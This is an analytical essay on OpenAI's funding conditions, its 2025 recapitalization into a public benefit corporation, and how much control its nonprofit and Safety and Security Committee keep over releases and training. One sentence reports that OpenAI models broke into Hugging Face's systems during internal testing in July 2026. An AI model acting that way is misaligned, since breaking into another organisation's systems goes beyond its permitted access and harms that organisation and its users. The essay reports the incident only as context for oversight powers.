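Either Hu's sources had described OpenAI's plan rather than the contract, as happened with SoftBank's terms a few months later, or the contract did require an end to nonprofit control and the investors didn't enforce it. One investor told The Information that the result was the "best outcome given the parameters that exist right now". The investor seems to have hoped for more, but the remark doesn't establish what the contract said. These investors seem to have cared more about removing the cap than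 about removing the nonprofit. Several of them, including SoftBank, Microsoft and Thrive Capital, had also joined the 2025 round, so they had a good deal to lose from a dispute over the earlier one.

SoftBank's board approved the last $22.5 billion on the condition that OpenAI complete its restructuring. The Information, which reported the approval, took it as a sign that SoftBank expected OpenAI to succeed.

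OpenAI completed the recapitalization on October 28, 2025, about two months before SoftBank's main deadline and nearly a year before the one in the 2024 notes. The for-profit arm became OpenAI Group PBC. The nonprofit still controls it, with powers that the attorneys general of California and Delaware helped shape. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft, whose consent OpenAI needed, gave up its position as OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, and that OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

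### What the nonprofit exchanged for the caps

The recapitalization removed the return caps and the nonprofit's claim to all profits above them. In exchange, the nonprofit received 26% of the shares and a warrant, which gives it the right to obtain more shares only if OpenAI's valuation rises tenfold over 15 years.

In late 2024, Transformer found that valuation experts could not say whether OpenAI's nonprofit was owed closer to $1 billion or $100 billion for what it was giving up. Rose Chan Loui, who directs UCLA Law's nonprofit program, inferred from OpenAI's tax filing that the nonprofit was probably entitled to no more than half of future profits. That would have capped its profit claim at $78.5 billion, half of OpenAI's valuation at the time, not counting the value of its control over the company.

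According to reports at the time, the nonprofit would receive a stake worth about $37.5 billion, or 24% of OpenAI's $157 billion valuation. It eventually received 26%, worth roughly $130 billion judging by the value of Microsoft's stake. Its percentage hardly rose in a year of negotiation, so nearly all of the increase in dollars came from OpenAI's higher valuation.

Whether this was a good exchange depends on how profitable OpenAI becomes. The waterfall in the Musk filing (2% for the nonprofit until investors had their $261 billion, then everything) allows a rough comparison:

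| Total profits paid out | Nonprofit's part under the old waterfall | Nonprofit's part with 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $4 billion | $52 billion |
| $353 billion | $92 billion | $92 billion |
| $1 trillion | $739 billion | $260 billion |

The nonprofit does better with shares only if OpenAI pays out less than about $353 billion in total. This comparison leaves out the warrant and assumes that later share issues do not reduce the nonprofit's 26% stake.

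Critics focused on the table's last row. In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, the blogger thezvi argued that most of the money OpenAI might ever make would come in futures where its profits exceed $1 trillion. The same post quotes the Midas Project, a watchdog group, which wrote that the caps already entitled the nonprofit to "the vast majority of the company's cash flows". In the table, this is true only at very high profits.

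The table also overstates what the nonprofit would have received under the old waterfall, because it leaves out investors after 2023. OpenAI took in $47.6 billion across the 2024 and 2025 rounds. If that money had been capped at six times the investment, like Microsoft's, investors could have collected another $286 billion before the nonprofit received most of the profits, and the break-even point would have been about $740 billion. The nonprofit probably still gave up some value on average, because its old claim was very valuable in the best outcomes, but it gained a stake that it can sell and that has value in ordinary outcomes too.

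In a letter about the May 2025 plan, Altman gave a different reason for dropping the caps. He wrote that they had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI development, but not when many companies were developing it. Strong competition would make investors less likely to reach the caps, so keeping them would have cost investors little. Yet these investors had made removing the caps a condition of funding.

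### The final payment

SoftBank paid the remaining $22.5 billion on December 26, 2025, according to its *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025). Together with the $7.5 billion from April, this completed its $30 billion investment. Co-investors put in $11 billion, $1 billion more than planned, bringing the total to $41 billion. SoftBank then owned about 11% of OpenAI, and two months later it agreed to invest another $30 billion.

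## Did the money force the restructuring?

SoftBank set a condition, OpenAI met it, and SoftBank paid. That sequence doesn't prove that the condition caused the restructuring, because OpenAI might have restructured anyway. The claim that the money forced the change rests on three premises:

1. OpenAI needed the capital.
2. It could not raise that capital under its old structure.
3. The investors' conditions drove the change, and management's own wishes did not.

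There is a fairly strong case that the money forced OpenAI to remove the return caps, but a weak case that it forced the company's onetime plan to end the nonprofit's control.

### Did OpenAI need the capital?

In 2019, OpenAI estimated that building AGI would take roughly $10 billion, according to the first restructuring plan it published in December 2024 (OpenAI, 2024). In a May 2025 letter to employees, Altman wrote that the company needed hundreds of billions of dollars and might eventually need trillions (OpenAI, 2025). Some of this was for customers rather than research, since he wrote that OpenAI could not meet demand and had to limit usage and run its systems slowly.

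OpenAI's lawyers made the same case to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). They pointed out that Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion that year and Google $75 billion, and that Musk had raised more than $12 billion for his AI company, xAI. They argued that if OpenAI could not keep up, companies without a charitable mission would end up controlling AGI.

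The main objection is that a charity has no duty to keep up with its competitors. Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter published that April, made this argument. Its signatories included Oliver Hart, a Nobel laureate known for his work on contracts. OpenAI's legal purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, and another organisation could build it. The letter quoted OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who said in 2019 that "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it". It also cited the Charter, in which OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first.

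OpenAI's lawyers relied on a different sentence of the Charter, which says OpenAI must be at the cutting edge to influence how AGI affects society. The two passages are compatible, but they leave open whether humanity is better off if OpenAI stays ahead of its rivals. Not for Private Gain replied that the best reason to think so was that a nonprofit controlled OpenAI, and the December plan would have ended that control. This was a strong objection to the December plan, but it has less force against the plan OpenAI eventually carried out, which kept the nonprofit in control.

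The objection also concerns what the board should have wanted, but whether the money forced the restructuring depends on the board's actual goal. The board had decided to stay at the frontier, and OpenAI could not do that without outside money.

### Could it have raised the money under the old structure?

OpenAI's lawyers told Bonta that many potential investors had declined to join recent rounds because of the company's structure, and that the investments it did secure were "conditioned on near-term structure changes". The December plan similarly said that investors wanted to back OpenAI but, at this scale, needed "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness".

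OpenAI had an interest in telling the regulator this, since it wanted the regulator to let the restructuring go ahead. The lawyers did not say how many investors had declined or who they were. They also overstated their case elsewhere in the letter, as Garrison Lovely, a journalist who obtained it, noted in his newsletter Obsolete. They accused a coalition of California nonprofits of a misconception for writing in April that OpenAI proposed to eliminate the nonprofit's control over its core work, but that was OpenAI's announced plan at the time.

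Lovely also thought the claim about reluctant investors contradicted an earlier Bloomberg report that the October 2024 round was oversubscribed, meaning investors offered more than OpenAI wanted to take. But both can be true. Suppose OpenAI wants $6.6 billion and approaches investors with $30 billion between them. If investors holding $20 billion of that decline because of the structure, the rest can still offer $10 billion, which is more than OpenAI wants.

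More importantly, the October investors were buying notes that came with a promise of restructuring. Their enthusiasm shows that OpenAI could raise plenty of money with that condition attached, but not what they would have paid for another capped interest.

A company can usually attract reluctant investors by lowering its price, but a return cap makes this less effective. An investor who puts in $10 billion under a cap of six times the investment can receive at most $60 billion. A lower price would give the investor a larger share of the profits, but the maximum would still be $60 billion. OpenAI would have to raise the multiple to compensate an investor who expects to reach that maximum.

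OpenAI could perhaps have offered investors a higher cap instead of abolishing caps. An investor who bought in at the SoftBank round's $300 billion valuation with a six-times cap would have reached it on paper only once OpenAI was worth $1.8 trillion, ignoring dilution. A cap of 20 or 50 times would have required a still higher valuation. The lawyers did not tell Bonta whether OpenAI had offered investors a higher cap before it agreed to abolish caps.

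Investors may have objected less to the cap than to owning an unfamiliar kind of stake. The lawyers complained that OpenAI could not offer "traditional and easy-to-understand equity". An ordinary share is easier to value, to compare with a competitor's, and eventually to sell on a stock market, and raising the cap would not have given investors any of those advantages.

Altman was more relaxed than the lawyers about fundraising, at least once OpenAI had decided to remove the caps. On the day OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control, O'Brien and Beaty (2025) quoted him in *OpenAI’s CEO just ditched a months-long effort to abandon non-profit control* as saying that it would "maybe be easier" to raise money as a "fully normal company", but that the new plan was "well over the bar" of what OpenAI needed. Altman added that some investors did not care about the mission and that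 OpenAI was happy to do without their money.

OpenAI probably could not have raised as much, as quickly and at such a high valuation if it had kept the old caps on investors' returns. There is little evidence that it had to end the nonprofit's control to raise that money.

### How a deadline creates leverage

The sum at stake overstates the pressure that a funding condition puts on a company, because the company may be able to replace the money. The pressure comes from the difference between the promised money and the next best offer:

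cost of missing the deadline = value of the promised money − value of the best replacement

Suppose an investor has agreed to invest $10 billion in a company at a valuation of $300 billion, but will withhold the money if the company misses a deadline to restructure. Another investor offers the same amount at a valuation of $200 billion. The company would have to give that investor 5% of its shares instead of about 3.3%. If the company really is worth $300 billion, the extra shares are worth $5 billion, so missing the deadline costs it $5 billion rather than $10 billion. If no one else will invest, the cost can be much more than $10 billion, because the company may have to cancel projects it has already started.

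Losing the money usually harms a company more as the deadline approaches, because the company signs contracts that depend on it. In the usual hold-up problem, the investor exploits this by asking for better terms before paying again. SoftBank had largely given up that option by agreeing on the price of both tranches in advance, so it could not ask for more as long as OpenAI met the condition.

The deadline also gave leverage to anyone else whose consent OpenAI needed. Suppose a restructuring is worth $5 billion to a company for reasons unrelated to the funding, and missing the deadline would cost it another $5 billion. The company would then concede up to $10 billion to a partner with a veto, compared with up to $5 billion if there were no deadline. SoftBank's condition thus probably strengthened Microsoft's bargaining position.

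Contract theory also explains why investors write such conditions. In a 1992 paper, Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton modeled a founder who needs an investor's money but cares about things other than profit. The founder and investor cannot write a contract that covers every future decision, so they have to agree on who will decide. In some cases the best arrangement is for the founder to decide when things go well and the investor when they go badly. Kaplan and Stromberg found many venture contracts that work roughly like this.

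Under the announced terms, SoftBank could pay less if OpenAI missed the date, but it gained no votes or board seats. OpenAI's nonprofit corresponds to the founder in the model, who cares about something besides profit. The nonprofit's charitable purpose made it hard to give an investor control when a target was missed, so withholding money was easier to write into a contract.

Withholding the $10 billion also became less attractive to SoftBank over time. At the agreed price, that money bought about 3.3% of OpenAI. Microsoft's stake after the recapitalization implies that OpenAI was worth about $500 billion by October 2025, which made the same shares worth almost $17 billion. By withholding the money, SoftBank would have given up a paper gain of nearly $7 billion, though the gain would have been smaller if the restructuring had failed, since the valuation partly reflected its success. The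 threat was therefore more credible in March than in October, although SoftBank could still have used it to bargain.

### Did management want the change anyway?

OpenAI was discussing the restructuring before the first conditional round. It told Bonta in May 2025 that the nonprofit's board had been considering a reorganisation "for the past year", which means since about May 2024. The company closed the conditional round in October 2024.

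This doesn't settle the matter, because investors can influence a company long before they sign a contract. Lovely wrote that investors had reportedly been uneasy about the nonprofit's control ever since its board dismissed Altman in November 2023. By the spring of 2024, OpenAI's managers would have known what investors wanted, and they may have begun planning the restructuring in response.

Still, people inside OpenAI had their own reasons to want a change. The return caps applied to employees as well as investors, and some employees held large stakes. Co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who had already left the company, said at the Musk trial in 2026 that his stake was worth about $7 billion (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). Altman also told reporters in May 2025 that better access to capital would make it easier to buy other companies and do "other normal things".

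One part of the December plan went beyond any known contract term set by investors. OpenAI proposed that a new PBC would "run and control" the business while the nonprofit hired its own staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. In a later comparison, Not for Private Gain described the proposed nonprofit as entirely separate, with no explicit connection to AI safety.

OpenAI's stated reason for restructuring was that its structure did not let the board directly consider investors' interests. Not for Private Gain answered that the board could already consider those interests as long as this served the mission. The existing structure only stopped the board from favouring investors at the mission's expense, as it was meant to.

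The same group asked why simplifying the ownership claims required ending the nonprofit's control. It quoted a court filing in which OpenAI said its investors had insisted on terms that let some withdraw from funding commitments and others reclaim their money with interest if OpenAI "fails to simplify its capital structure".

Apart from this filing, the terms of the 2024 contract are known only from journalists. The filing confirms that some investors had a right to a refund with interest, and it describes the trigger in terms of capital structure, without mentioning control. OpenAI's lawyers wrote it while the company still planned to end the nonprofit's control, so they cannot have worded it to fit the later plan. However, they were defending OpenAI against Musk and may have preferred to make the condition sound harmless. Together with SoftBank's announcement, the filing makes it more likely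 that neither round required the nonprofit to give up control.

#### A condition can help the managers who accept it

Alternatively, OpenAI's managers may have welcomed the condition. A chief executive who wants to restructure, but expects the board or a regulator to resist, can accept funding that depends on the restructuring. Refusing the plan, which would have cost the company nothing before the funding round, could then cost it billions of dollars, and the chief executive can present the plan as a necessity.

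OpenAI's lawyers cited the funding conditions to Bonta as a reason the restructuring mattered. According to JBizNews' *Altman Concludes Testimony in Musk Trial, Denies Nonprofit Promises*, OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, testified that the restructuring was a condition of investments by SoftBank and Thrive Capital. (JBizNews is a minor outlet and its article misdates one event, but this testimony agrees with SoftBank's announcement.) Not for Private Gain evidently reflected a similar suspicion. It urged the attorneys general to ask whether the board had formally approved a round with such conditions, and what information the board had at the time.

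Two facts count against the stronger version of this theory, in which managers sought the condition to help them overcome resistance, rather than only using it as an argument afterwards. First, SoftBank's announced condition did not cover the end of nonprofit control, the most contested part of the plan. Managers seeking a condition for this purpose would have asked for one that did. Second, they would have been taking a large risk, because the 2024 investors could demand their money back if the plan failed.

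Management also probably didn't need help persuading its own board. A former employee told Lovely that Altman loyalists held a supermajority of the seats. That is one opinion from an anonymous, hostile source, but most of the directors had joined after Altman's failed dismissal in 2023, and the board publicly supported the restructuring. If the condition was meant to pressure anyone, it was more likely the attorneys general.

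The most plausible account is that investors and management both wanted ordinary shares, and the contracts made the change an obligation with a deadline. Management then added the end of nonprofit control to the plan, perhaps because it expected investors to like it.

### What the reversal of May 2025 shows

OpenAI changed its plan partway through the restructuring, so we can test what its investors required. In December 2024 it proposed to remove the caps on returns and end the nonprofit's control. In May 2025 it still planned to remove the caps but decided to leave the nonprofit in control. If investors had required an end to nonprofit control, OpenAI should have lost funding or had to renegotiate after that decision.

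| Arrangement | Return caps | Nonprofit control | SoftBank's conditional money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure since 2019 | Kept | Kept | SoftBank could withhold it |
| December 2024 plan | Removed | Ended | Due if completed on time |
| May 2025 plan | Removed | Kept | Paid in full |

As far as is publicly known, OpenAI lost nothing from the reversal. Altman said the same day that SoftBank's investment was still expected. About a week later, SoftBank's finance chief, Yoshimitsu Goto, said that "nothing has really changed", NBC DFW reported. He also called the new plan "something that we expected".

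Goto's reaction may mean that SoftBank cared about the caps and not about who controlled OpenAI, or that it cared about control but judged that the nonprofit would have less of it from then on. Lovely took the second view and argued that the new plan kept the appearance of nonprofit control while changing its substance. The old company had to put the mission first, but the directors of a PBC do not, and the nonprofit's power to dismiss them doesn't change their legal duties while they serve.

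Lovely was right that the directors' duties would change, and investors probably welcomed that. But the timing favours the first reading. SoftBank announced its condition in March 2025, when OpenAI still planned to end the nonprofit's control, and even then it asked only for a change to the economic waterfall. Goto also had reason to sound untroubled, because SoftBank had already paid its part of the first tranche and had its own shareholders to reassure.

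The test is less informative about the caps, because OpenAI never proposed a plan that kept them. SoftBank had a contractual right to pay less if the caps stayed, but nobody knows whether it would have done so. The available evidence suggests that the money put heavy pressure on OpenAI to remove the caps and little or none to end the nonprofit's control.

OpenAI attributed the reversal to conversations with civic leaders and with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, both of whom could have sued to block the restructuring. Investors had apparently asked for nothing on this point, so the attorneys general's success doesn't show that a regulator can overcome investors with billions of dollars at stake.

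The deadline may even have helped the nonprofit keep control. OpenAI had until the end of 2025 to finish restructuring, and a court fight with two attorneys general could easily have lasted longer. The contracts didn't require ending the nonprofit's control, so dropping that part of the plan was the easiest way to complete the required changes in time.

Keeping the nonprofit in control also meant that OpenAI did not have to argue about how much the nonprofit should receive for giving up that control. Musk had offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets in February 2025, which gave critics a figure for what control might be worth. OpenAI's lawyers called the bid a sham and told Bonta that it was irrelevant anyway because the nonprofit was no longer giving up control.

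### Microsoft's consent

OpenAI also needed Microsoft to agree. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Said to Be Key Holdout for OpenAI Restructuring Plan* (2025) reported on the day of the reversal that Microsoft, which had invested $13.75 billion, was the biggest holdout among investors. It wanted to be sure that the new structure protected its investment. Microsoft had a valuable claim under the old arrangement and wanted to know what it would get in exchange, but it did not object to ordinary shares as such.

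The negotiation took nearly a year, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Gives Microsoft 27% Stake, Completes For-Profit Shift* (2025). Microsoft obtained a 27% stake and access to OpenAI's technology until 2032, including models that reach AGI. According to Not for Private Gain, the earlier contract had given Microsoft no right to AGI technologies, which OpenAI had reserved for the nonprofit to govern.

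The outcome is what hold-up theory predicts when one party has a veto and the other has a deadline, but it doesn't prove that the deadline got Microsoft better terms. Microsoft also made concessions, including giving up its right of first refusal (the first chance to supply OpenAI's new cloud computing), and it had a lot to lose if OpenAI ran short of money. OpenAI would have needed Microsoft's consent even without SoftBank's condition, but it could have taken longer to get it.

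### Musk's lawsuit

Musk could have undone the restructuring in court, though he did not have a veto. He had sued OpenAI in 2024, alleging that Altman and Brockman had betrayed the charity he helped to fund. Wang reported that Musk wanted the defendants, who included Microsoft, to give up as much as $134 billion to the charity. He also asked the judge to remove Altman and Brockman and to unwind earlier transactions where necessary to restore the original mission.

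Musk's case went to trial in the spring of 2026, months after OpenAI had completed the recapitalization and SoftBank had paid. So the investors did not require Musk to lose before they released their money, and they accepted the risk that a court might later reverse some of what they had paid for.

That risk receded on May 18, 2026, when nine jurors found, after deliberating for less than two hours, that Musk had sued too late (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the case. Because the verdict rested on timing, it did not settle whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust.

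The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI's plans for a stock market listing stayed on track after the verdict. Musk wrote on social media that he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026).

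## Which powers moved and which stayed with OpenAI's nonprofit

The structure OpenAI adopted on October 28, 2025 remained in place after Musk's case was dismissed. OpenAI says the nonprofit still controls the business. The nonprofit does choose the company's directors, but control also depends on whose interests those directors must serve, who else can remove them, and who can stop a product. The nonprofit now has less power on most of these points than before.

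Most of the terms are in two documents. One is the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), a contract that Bonta's office made with the nonprofit in return for not opposing the restructuring. The other is a statement of no objection from Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the statement's main commitments, which are nearly the same as California's.

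| Power | Before October 28, 2025 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Claim on profits | A small share at first, then everything above investors' caps | 26% of the shares at closing, plus a warrant |
| Appointing and removing directors | The nonprofit's board managed the business itself | The nonprofit alone appoints PBC directors; it can remove them, and so can two-thirds of shareholders, within limits |
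| Dismissing the chief executive | Simple majority of the nonprofit's board | Two-thirds of the PBC's non-employee directors |
| Directors' duties | Mission first in every decision | Mission only on safety and security; a balance of interests elsewhere |
| Approval of major changes | The nonprofit decided, though Microsoft could block some changes | The PBC needs the nonprofit's written approval for six kinds of change |
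| Declaring that AGI has arrived | The nonprofit's board | OpenAI, subject to an expert panel |
| Authority to halt | The nonprofit's board could halt any activity | The nonprofit's safety committee can halt releases; its power over training is unclear |

SoftBank's announced condition accounts for only the change in the first row. The other changes came with OpenAI's choice of a PBC and its negotiations with Microsoft and the two attorneys general.

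### What the nonprofit owns

When the recapitalization closed, the nonprofit held 26% of OpenAI, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The nonprofit's percentage falls when the company sells new shares. Not For Private Gain (2026) valued the stake at close to $200 billion in September 2026, or about 23% of OpenAI's $852 billion valuation that March.

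The nonprofit holds a warrant, which is a right to buy OpenAI shares at a set price. The warrant depends on the share price rising tenfold over 15 years, and the further the share price ends above the set price, the more shares the nonprofit receives. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the warrant covers. For example, if the share price started at $100 and the warrant covered 10 million shares at $1,000 each, a final price of $1,250 would make it worth $2.5 billion, or 2 million shares. At $2,000 it would be worth $10 billion, or 5 million shares, and at $1,000 or below it would be worth nothing.

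A tax filing gives some idea of the real warrant's value. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that the nonprofit held $140.2 billion in equity at the end of 2025 and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares. Those rights are most likely the warrant, which would mean it added almost a fifth to the value of the nonprofit's stake.

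Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) raised the concern that the warrant rewards the nonprofit for speed and might bias its decisions about releasing models. This seems a fairly weak objection to the warrant, because OpenAI says the share price will be tested in about 2040, and holding back a model for three months should hardly affect the price then. The nonprofit's ordinary shares create a more immediate conflict. If a halt cut OpenAI's value by 10%, the nonprofit would lose about $20 billion on paper.

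### The Class N stock

The nonprofit's power over the board comes from a separate class of shares, called *Class N stock*. Selling ordinary shares, or owning a smaller percentage of them, does not reduce this power. Under the California Attorney General's memorandum, the nonprofit has the sole right to appoint PBC directors and can also remove them for as long as it holds the Class N stock. The PBC also needs the nonprofit's written approval to:

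- amend its corporate governance guidelines;
- amend the article of its certificate of incorporation that states the mission;
- sell the company or its material assets;
- issue more Class N stock;
- create other shares that vote on electing directors, with an exception for some stock used in acquisitions;
- change its certificate or bylaws in a way that particularly harms the holder of the Class N stock.

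The PBC does not need the nonprofit's written approval for ordinary business decisions, such as signing computing contracts, setting launch dates and selling shares that carry no vote in electing directors. It could therefore agree to many kinds of funding condition by itself.

Other shareholders cannot appoint directors, but they can remove some. Not For Private Gain found that the PBC's certificate allows a two-thirds vote of shareholders to dismiss a director, up to a third of the board in any twelve months. The group worried that investors could use this power against directors they thought cared too much about the mission.

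They would find that difficult at present. If each share carries one vote and the nonprofit votes its 26% against a removal, the other shareholders need 66.7 of the remaining 74 percentage points, or about 90% of the other shares. They could not succeed without Microsoft's votes. If the nonprofit's stake fell to 10%, they would need only about 74% of the other shares. The nonprofit would still appoint the replacement.

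The power to dismiss the chief executive has moved further from the nonprofit. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025 to make it harder to fire* (2026) reported evidence from David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified for Musk. Schizer found that bylaws adopted in October 2025 require a two-thirds vote of the PBC's non-employee directors for dismissal. Previously, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board was enough. Shopifreaks is a small newsletter and Schizer was one side's expert, but OpenAI's lawyers could easily have corrected a false claim about the text of the bylaws.

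The PBC's board now appears to have eight non-employee directors, so six would have to agree to dismiss the chief executive. A simple majority of the nonprofit's eleven-member board would also be six, but the two directors who serve only on that board no longer have a vote. The nonprofit could still force a dismissal by replacing PBC directors who refused, but that would be slower and much more conspicuous than the vote that removed Altman in 2023.

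The nonprofit's board also gave up its sole authority to declare that OpenAI had reached AGI. Such a declaration would effectively have ended the Microsoft partnership. An independent expert panel must now verify any such declaration, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*.

### When directors must ignore shareholders

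A PBC's directors normally balance shareholders' interests against the public benefit. The attorneys general obtained an exception for safety and security issues. The California Attorney General's memorandum requires the PBC's board to decide these issues by the mission alone, without regard to shareholders' financial interests. OpenAI put this rule in the article of the PBC's certificate that states the mission, so the PBC cannot remove it without the nonprofit's approval.

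Suppose OpenAI expects $3 billion in revenue from a new model, and testers find that it sometimes helps users plan cyberattacks. Directors could weigh that revenue against the risk under the ordinary duty, but under the exception they have to ask whether releasing the model would help or hinder the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity.

This rule is strict about shareholders' interests but leaves much room for argument about what serves the mission. OpenAI's lawyers had already told Bonta that the company must stay at the frontier to pursue its mission, which takes enormous amounts of money. A director could similarly argue for releasing the model because, without the $3 billion, OpenAI would fall behind and less careful companies would build AGI first. Revenue would then become relevant again as a means to the mission. The rule makes it harder to use this argument as a cover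 for investors' interests, but it probably does not exclude the argument.

Alnoor Ebrahim, a Tufts University professor quoted in Fortune (2026), pointed out that neither the nonprofit's mission nor the PBC's explicitly mentions safety, which makes it hard to hold either board accountable for it. OpenAI's Charter, which the PBC must publish as the principles it will follow, does address safety and includes a promise to stop competing with a careful project that is close to AGI. But Not For Private Gain noted that the promise would legally bind the PBC only if it were in the PBC's certificate, which it is not.

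### The Safety and Security Committee

The nonprofit exercises its safety powers through its board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. The chair cannot serve as a PBC director but can attend all PBC board meetings and receives the same information as the directors. Other committee members can sit on both boards.

Under the California Attorney General's memorandum, one of the SSC's two main powers over the company is to require safety measures "up to and including" a halt to a model's release, even if the model stays within the risk thresholds that apply to it. OpenAI sets these thresholds in its Preparedness Framework, its policy for deciding when a model is safe to release. The SSC can therefore hold back a model that scores just below a threshold if it suspects that the tests missed something.

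The PBC must also sign a contract that gives the SSC "an effective approval right" over its actions relating to safety and security. A right to approve is potentially stronger than a right to intervene, since the company must get approval before it acts. Neither this contract nor the September 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority is public, so outsiders cannot tell which actions need approval.

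### Can the committee stop a training run?

The memorandum mentions releases but not training runs, even though a model can do damage before it is released. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform, while OpenAI was testing them internally.

The committee's authority arguably extends to training. The board resolution, as the memorandum quotes it, lets the SSC oversee safety practices "with respect to model development and deployment", and training is the main part of model development. The approval right covers actions relating to safety and security "as described above", which seems to refer to that passage. The SSC's power to require safety measures is also general, and halting a release is the most severe example.

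That last point can also count against the wider reading. If the most the SSC can require is halting a release, it may not be able to stop a training run. The approval right must also be "consistent with current practice prior to the Recapitalization". If the committee previously reviewed only finished models, OpenAI could argue that the right still covers only those.

The Preparedness Framework calls for development to stop once a model reaches a critical level of capability, as Not For Private Gain described. However, the framework is the company's own policy, which it can revise.

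The SSC can clearly withhold a release. It probably also has some authority to order a training pause of limited length, at least if it says what must be fixed before training resumes. The text gives the least support for an open-ended stop, which the nonprofit might have to obtain indirectly by appointing PBC directors willing to order it.

### The same people on both boards

The nonprofit's powers matter less if the people who hold them also run the company. As of October 2026, nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors also sat on the PBC's board: Altman, Bret Taylor (who chairs both), Adam D'Angelo, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Paul Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi, Nicole Seligman, David Vélez and Robin Vince. The nonprofit added Vélez and Vince, who both run banks, to the two boards in July.

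Kolter and Paul Christiano serve only on the nonprofit's board. The OpenAI Foundation announced that Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, joined the board and the SSC in September 2026. His appointment came about seven weeks before the attorneys general's late-October deadline for OpenAI to have a second director who served only on the nonprofit's board. Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. The SSC therefore has at least one member who is openly worried about the company's course, although he can only observe the PBC's board.

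*OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review from October 2026, concluded that the appointment met the minimum requirement but not its intent. A year earlier, in Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who helped organise the Not For Private Gain letters, had made the underlying objection that a power to dismiss the PBC's directors means little when the nonprofit's directors would mostly be dismissing themselves. Not For Private Gain added that if most of the directors were loyal to the company, the power would mainly protect them from large shareholders such as Microsoft. It cited a Financial Times report that OpenAI had considered special voting rights for the nonprofit in February 2025, possibly to fend off Musk's takeover bid.

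OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance". The argument has some merit, since directors who attend the company's meetings know far more about it than a separate board would. Todor Markov, another former employee, told Obsolete that the overlap matters somewhat less because the nonprofit's directors have a legal duty to the mission, which the attorneys general can enforce. Directors who serve on both boards must also take annual training on the difference between their two roles.

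But training cannot remove a conflict of interest. Not For Private Gain pointed out that the companies Vélez and Vince run are OpenAI customers. A majority of the PBC's directors must be independent. Employees and managers don't count as independent, but the PBC's board otherwise decides who does.

Robert Weissman, co-president of the advocacy group Public Citizen, went further in 2025, telling The Philadelphia Inquirer that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. In May 2026, Kolter testified that the SSC had twice formally requested delays to models, which is evidence against the strongest version of this claim. His testimony doesn't show whether nine directors with duties to shareholders would support a halt that cost the company billions.

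### Who decides what counts as a safety issue?

The mission-only rule applies to safety and security issues, a term the memorandum does not define. The PBC's directors will often be the first to judge whether a decision raises such an issue, and they may see it as a commercial decision instead. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain noted that OpenAI had still not publicly explained how it interprets the term.

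The rule expressly covers all actions and decisions of SSC members in that role, so the PBC's directors can hardly treat a matter as purely commercial once the committee takes it up. But the committee has to know about the matter first. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had staff to help them oversee the company. The PBC must provide any staff and resources that the nonprofit reasonably needs, and the nonprofit's board makes the final decision if the two disagree, so the SSC could get more help if that board insisted.

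The boundary matters for funding conditions. Suppose an investor offers the PBC $5 billion on the condition that it launches a model by June. When the PBC's board considers the offer in January, accepting it looks like an ordinary financing decision, so directors may weigh shareholders' interests. In May, the SSC finds a serious flaw in the model. The directors must now ignore what shareholders would lose by a delay, but the company may already have committed the $5 billion to a data centre. The rule applies to the May decision and probably not to the January decision that made a delay so expensive. The SSC could prevent this by treating launch deadlines in funding contracts as a safety matter from the start, but nobody outside OpenAI knows whether it does.

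### Decisions outside safety

On everything else, the PBC's directors have the ordinary balancing duty, whereas the old operating agreement put the mission first. Not For Private Gain called it regrettable that the stricter rule does not explicitly cover other areas where mission and profit might conflict, such as lobbying. If a proposed safety law would cost OpenAI money, its directors may now count that as a reason to oppose the law.

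In OpenAI's favour, an ordinary PBC's balancing duty would have covered safety too, and no nonprofit would have chosen its directors. But OpenAI did not have to accept a balancing duty to issue ordinary shares. In May 2025, Not For Private Gain pointed out that a PBC's certificate can change its directors' default obligations, and OpenAI's final certificate does this for safety and security. SoftBank's announced condition did not forbid extending the same wording to all decisions, and OpenAI could probably have done so, although investors might have paid less for its shares.

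### Who can enforce the terms

The two attorneys general have the main power to enforce these commitments. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. Disputes under the California Attorney General's memorandum go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The memorandum applies only to its parties, so an employee or outside watchdog probably could not sue under it. It contains no schedule of fines, so a court would have to decide the remedy for a breach.

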